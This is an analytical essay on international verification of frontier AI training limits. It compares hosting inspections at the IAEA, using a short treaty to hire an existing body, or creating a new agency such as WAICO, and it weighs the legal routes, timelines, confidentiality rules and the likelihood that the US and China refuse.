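Safeguards agreements require the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and a text on Iran reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) repeats the duty. The Agency has long inspected uranium enrichment plants under arrangements that limit what inspectors see of the centrifuges. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a special commission can hear disputes between a member state and the organization over leaks.

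AI would be a much harder test of these rules. The traces of material on a swab from a nuclear plant do not let anyone rebuild the plant, whereas a copy of a model's weights is the whole product, and a thief could start using it the same day. Baker and colleagues therefore favour devices that both sides have examined, which would analyse the data on site and release only the result. Until such devices work, inspectors could count chips and read electricity meters without access to a model.

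The existing rules probably suit that limited job, but they look too weak for an inspectorate that held copies of models or re-ran companies' code. If an OPCW inspector leaked a company's secrets, the Director-General could discipline the inspector and, in a serious case, waive immunity from prosecution. But under the confidentiality annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so the company could not recover its losses from the organization.

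## Frontier AI: an existing host, a short new agreement or a new agency

An inspectorate for frontier AI would need new specialists, new equipment and stricter secrecy rules wherever states put it. Advocates of international oversight disagree about where it should go. Some want each existing agency to take on AI in its own field. Others want states to sign a short agreement to use an existing inspectorate, or to create a new agency only for AI.

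### AI work inside each agency

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil, who directs technology policy at a Washington think tank, argues against a single AI agency because the risks are so varied. Autonomous weapons raise questions of arms control, facial recognition threatens civil liberties, and poor countries' lack of AI is a development problem, so one agency would need a different policy for each. Governments also disagree more about AI than they did about nuclear weapons. Washington, Beijing and Moscow all thought nuclear proliferation harmful, whereas experts still dispute AI's long-term dangers. Nabil recommends that the UN start mostly voluntary, non-military projects on problems its agencies already understand.

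*International AI Institutions* describes two legal versions of this approach. In the first, existing law already covers AI because its principles apply to any technology, so states need only reaffirm and clarify it. In the second, states adapt existing institutions and treaties. Scholars have proposed adding a coordinating committee on AI to the G20, and changing the mandate of UNESCO's AI research centre or of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment. States could also attach explanatory memoranda to existing treaties, and treaty bodies could pass resolutions applying those treaties to AI.

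The approach suits AI inside a ship or a car, but it leaves a gap in oversight of the general-purpose model itself, because each agency could examine only the uses in its own field.

Nabil does not claim to fill that gap. He thinks an agency like the IAEA would be a poor fit for AI because private companies lead the field and AI's main ingredients are digital and easy to obtain. He wrote after the UN debates of October 2023, and later research on counting chips has weakened the second reason, at least for the largest models. He also acknowledges that some problems may eventually require new institutions.

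### A short agreement that hires an inspectorate

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has eleven articles and no secretariat. Because it gave verification to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957, the negotiators did not have to design a board, a budget or an inspectors' code of conduct. States that had ratified before the treaty took effect had to start negotiating with the IAEA within 180 days and finish within a further eighteen months.

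A treaty on frontier AI could be short. The parties would agree on a limit, promise to declare their large data centres, and commit to concluding an inspection agreement with a named organization by a fixed date. That organization would already have procedures for visits, sampling and disputes, and a legal status that most governments recognise. It would gain access through the written consent of each state it inspects, the method that has worked best for the IAEA.

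The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a limited precedent because it gave the IAEA far more nuclear work without giving it a new subject. Article III requires safeguards agreements to be "in accordance with the Statute" of the IAEA. That caused no difficulty, because the Agency had written its first general safeguards rules in 1961 and the new work concerned the same materials and plants.

### A body only for AI

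China has already founded a new agency, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed on 26 July 2025 (CGTN, 2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will be based, with Guterres present (Magliveras, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). A month later, the number of signatories had risen to 38 (ChinaTechNews, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026).

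China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first member to ratify and would push to get the organization working, Xinhua reported in Chinese. WAICO therefore had a treaty and a host city in late 2026 but was not yet operating.

WAICO's planned work is far removed from inspection. It will start with training and technical help for developing countries, then match countries that need AI with suppliers, and then support the UN's role, according to a Xinhua report from July. The same report describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation whose members will face no unnecessary limits on their AI development. A council will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.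 Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres told the same audience that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

Some of its supporters want much more than the 29 states agreed to. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), published eight days after the signing, Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University proposes that WAICO set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. States would begin with a framework convention and add protocols as they reached agreement, including one for a facility that evaluates frontier models. Huang argues that general international bodies lack the technical knowledge AI requires. WAICO could still grow in that direction, as the IAEA did after beginning mainly as a promoter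 of nuclear technology, but WAICO's founders have promised members a light touch.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has drafted the most demanding version. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from the view that AI far more able than people in every mental task could cause human extinction, and that even a ten per cent chance of this is unacceptable. They would halt progress towards such systems until researchers can make them safe, which might take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so the halt would have to cover every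 country.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit others. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council would let the parties change the rules quickly. Their proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The parties would also restrict some research into better algorithms.

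The number 16 fits the thresholds because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need 19 days to reach the lower threshold and more than five years to reach the upper one. At that speed they perform about 1.6 × 10²² operations a month. The limits are still severe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so its makers could not lawfully train another like it. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful technology and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not exist.

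A milder plan would put off the decision until the danger is clearer. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty", which would require developers to submit to audits if they train models above a computing threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. The plan needs a new treaty but hardly any new organization. Its weak point is that an American or British institute would often be judging companies that its own government wants to succeed.

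### What the IAEA Statute covers

The IAEA is the most frequently mentioned host, so the wording of its Statute matters. Under Article II, the Agency aims to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The Statute defines fissionable material but not atomic energy, and the Agency has interpreted the term broadly. In 2020 it sent coronavirus testing equipment to more than a hundred countries, reasoning that the laboratory method was "nuclear-derived" because early versions used radioactive markers. The link was thin, but members were receiving help and did not have to admit inspectors.

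Article III.A.5 allows the Agency to safeguard materials, equipment, facilities and information that it supplies or supervises, to keep anyone from using them for a military purpose. The Agency may also apply safeguards "at the request of the parties" to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement", or, at a single state's request, to that state's activities "in the field of atomic energy".

Read strictly, the words about atomic energy limit only a request from a single state. A lawyer could therefore argue that an AI agreement between two states is an "arrangement" that the Agency may safeguard if both ask. This seems to be the best textual argument for the IAEA as a host, but it is probably wrong. An interpreter has to read "any arrangement" in context and in light of Article II. The clause opens with fissionable material and describes safeguards as a guard against military use, whereas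 a training limit would apply to a civilian chatbot as much as to a weapon. Article XII, on what inspectors do, is about reactor designs, nuclear material and the records that account for it.

A second provision, Article III.B.1, requires the Agency to act in conformity with UN policies for "safeguarded worldwide disarmament", but it governs how the Agency conducts its existing activities and does not add new ones. Some technology companies are arranging to run data centres on nuclear power. The Agency might be able to inspect the reactors, but its authority would not extend to the data centres.

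Members can change all this by ratifying an amendment under Article XVIII. Any member may propose one, and the Director General must circulate the text at least ninety days before the General Conference considers it.

### One request by five routes

Suppose two members of the IAEA have agreed not to allow any training run above 10²⁵ operations, but their agreement does not mention inspectors. One of them suspects a data centre in the other's territory of exceeding the limit and asks the IAEA to check. The site has 100,000 H100s, which could pass the limit in three days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

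| Route | Who must consent | Majority | Likely time | Can the inspected state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation: members agree that the Statute already covers AI arrangements | In practice, every member | Consensus in the General Conference | One annual session if nobody objects | Yes, by objecting |
| Board decision | Both parties to the limit, then the Board | Simple majority of governors voting; two-thirds for the budget | Weeks | Yes, by not joining the request |
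| Amendment of the Statute | Two-thirds of members, about 120 | Two-thirds of those voting in the General Conference, before the ratifications | 16 months at best, decades at worst | Not alone, but it can leave the Agency or refuse a later inspection agreement |
| Security Council resolution | The Council; the Agency, if the Council wants its help | Nine of fifteen, with no veto | Weeks once the Council agrees | Yes, if it has a veto or a protector with one |
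| Separate agreement | Every party, including the inspected state, and the host | The parties' signatures and ratifications; a majority in the host's board | Six months to several years | Yes, by not signing |

The present Statute does not allow the request, because a single state may ask the Agency to safeguard only its own activities. If the other state joined the request, the Board could vote quickly; it took six weeks to authorise the Agency's work on the 2015 Iran deal. But the governors would first have to accept the broad reading of "any arrangement". If only a bare majority did, the inspected state would have credible legal grounds to change its mind and refuse entry to inspectors.

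Agreement among all the members would be far stronger, because a later agreement between the parties counts directly in interpreting a treaty. If the General Conference adopted the reading by consensus, it could settle the matter in one session, without ratifications. Members have reached consensus on hard subjects, such as the state-level concept in 2014, but in that case they agreed that the Agency had gained no new powers.

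An amendment would give the IAEA the authority it lacks, but not necessarily access to data centres. IAEA membership does not oblige a state to accept inspections, which is why the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to create that duty. Unless the amendment also obliged members to open their data centres, the Agency would still need an agreement with each state it wanted to inspect. An amendment that included this duty would be much harder to ratify.

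The Security Council could order the inspected state to open the site. In 1991, the first IAEA team reached Iraq about six weeks after the Council's resolution. A Council order would not expand the IAEA's powers under its Statute, so the Council would do better to create its own inspectorate. The United States and China could each veto either measure if it were directed at them.

The remaining option is a separate agreement, the only route that reliably produces both a duty and access. If the parties choose the IAEA, its Statute is still an obstacle, but they could get round it by creating a small, legally separate body that uses the Agency's buildings, administration and training. The International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants, in Geneva, is a precedent. It is an independent organization, but it relies on the World Intellectual Property Organization for administration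 and shares its head. An AI body of this kind would be new in law, so its members could write a mandate that fits the work and leave out the IAEA's Board, whose seats reflect skill in nuclear technology.

### Are existing bodies faster?

Supporters of existing bodies usually promise speed. The dates give them less help than one might expect.

| Arrangement | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
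| IAEA, a new agency | President Eisenhower proposes it, December 1953 | Statute takes effect, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by an existing agency | States sign the treaty, July 1968 | First full safeguards agreement takes effect, in Finland, February 1972 | 3 years 7 months |
| Additional Protocol, by an existing agency | Programme 93+2 begins, December 1993 | Board approves the model, May 1997 | 3 years 5 months |
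| OPCW, a new agency | States sign the convention, January 1993 | Inspections begin, June 1997 | 4 years 5 months |
| American–Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles, with no agency | Leaders sign, December 1987 | Inspections begin, July 1988 | 7 months |
| Iran deal, by an existing agency | Parties agree, July 2015 | Full verification begins, January 2016 | 6 months |
| WAICO, a new agency without inspectors | China proposes it, July 2025 | 29 states sign, July 2026 | 12 months |

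The different starting points affect the comparison. The IAEA's timeline starts with Eisenhower's speech, before any negotiation, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty's starts at signature, nearly three years after the first American draft. On the other hand, the IAEA had no working safeguards system in 1957 but had one by 1968, when the treaty gave it the verification role. Völkerrechtsblog's remark that the Statute took many years to conclude is hard to reconcile with its adoption in October 1956, less than three years after the speech.

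Getting each state's consent usually took longer than getting an organization in place. Finland concluded its safeguards agreement promptly, but the agreement covering West Germany, Italy and their neighbours took effect only in February 1977. Australia brought its Additional Protocol into force in December 1997, seven months after the Board approved the model. The United States signed its protocol in 1998 but did not bring it into force until January 2009, because the Senate had to consent and Congress then had to pass a law letting inspectors into private premises. Congress would also have to let inspectors into American data centres, whether they worked for an existing agency or a new one.

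Amending the IAEA's Statute has become slower as the Agency has grown. The amendment adopted in 1961 took sixteen months to enter into force, the 1970 one two years and eight months, and the 1984 one over five years. The two adopted in 1999 had still not entered into force in 2025. If the IAEA needed an amendment before it could work on AI, it would probably start later than a new body.

Using an existing inspectorate saved time in the Iran deal. Its staff knew the plants, the subject lay within the Statute, and Iran wanted relief from sanctions that depended on the Agency's reports. The missile treaty was just as quick without any international staff. Americans and Soviets inspected each other's bases, and each kept a permanent team at the gate of a missile factory in the other's country. In both cases the governments already wanted the inspections. WAICO, by contrast, started quickly because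 its members did not have to accept inspections.

Once states had agreed to AI inspections, using an existing body as host might save a year or two in setting up immunities, staff rules, laboratories and confidentiality procedures. It would not help states reach that agreement any sooner.

### The risk to nuclear safeguards

Opponents of using the IAEA fear that AI oversight would damage the work it already does. They have reason to worry about money, since members have refused even to raise the Agency's budget in line with inflation. If governments paid for AI oversight out of the same budget, inspectors would have less time to spend at enrichment plants.

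Separate funding would deal with much of this. Members paid for the extra work under the Iran deal largely through voluntary contributions, at a planned cost of about €9 million a year. In the 1990s, the Agency also kept its Iraq team separate from the ordinary safeguards staff. But voluntary funding depends on a few rich governments, and for AI the most likely donors would be the countries whose companies the Agency was inspecting.

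The political risk is harder to contain. The OPCW's 2018 decision on attribution set off a long dispute, even though the new task was close to its original work. The organization kept functioning, and in July 2023 it confirmed the destruction of the last chemical stockpile declared by a member. Russia's objections to the IAEA's state-level concept took two years to calm, although the concept added no new subject to the Agency's work. A dispute about AI would have wider effects, because governments that have never accepted an Additional Protocol could cite the Agency's growing ambitions as a reason to keep refusing.

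The United States might react more strongly than any of them. It has stayed in the IAEA while leaving many other organizations, but it also opposes global governance of AI. Giving the Agency power over American AI laboratories would put those two positions in conflict, and nobody can be confident that the United States would put the nuclear work first. This seems the best reason to keep AI inspections legally separate, even if they shared a building and some staff with the Agency.

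### Refusal by the leading AI states

The other objection is that the United States and China would refuse any host. Both have given reason to think so. In August Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camp on AI, according to ChinaTechNews. China has put its effort into WAICO, which promises not to constrain its members. The United States would be as unlikely to let a WAICO inspector into its data centres as China would be to let in an American official.

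Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, doubts that states will ever create an IAEA for AI. He told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban is practically impossible, because developers keep advanced work secret and AI spreads quickly into many products. This is a strong argument against banning a technology that a billion people use, but a weaker one against limiting very large training runs, which need thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity.

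Refusal to allow inspections would defeat any plan that involves inspecting frontier laboratories, so it does not favour a new agency over an old one. It counts against plans that spend years perfecting the host first. It also gives some support to Scher and colleagues' arrangement, which puts the two leading states at the centre and lets each keep its own means of checking the other.

Powerful states have sometimes accepted inspection they could have avoided. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, although the treaty then under negotiation would not require it. The United States badly wanted the treaty and needed the signatures of industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan, which had complained that inspections would burden their companies and spare American ones. The agreement carrying out the offer took effect only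 in December 1980, and it lets the United States exclude any plant on national security grounds.

The United States and China might come to want similar assurances from each other, such as that the rival is not secretly training a far more powerful model. In July Kommersant reported that the two governments planned to hold consultations in September on the risks of the most advanced models. A bilateral channel suits both better than a vote in Vienna or New York, where neither controls the outcome. If the talks ever produced a limit that both wanted checked, they could start with their own inspectors, as the missile negotiators did, and bring in an international body when other countries joined.
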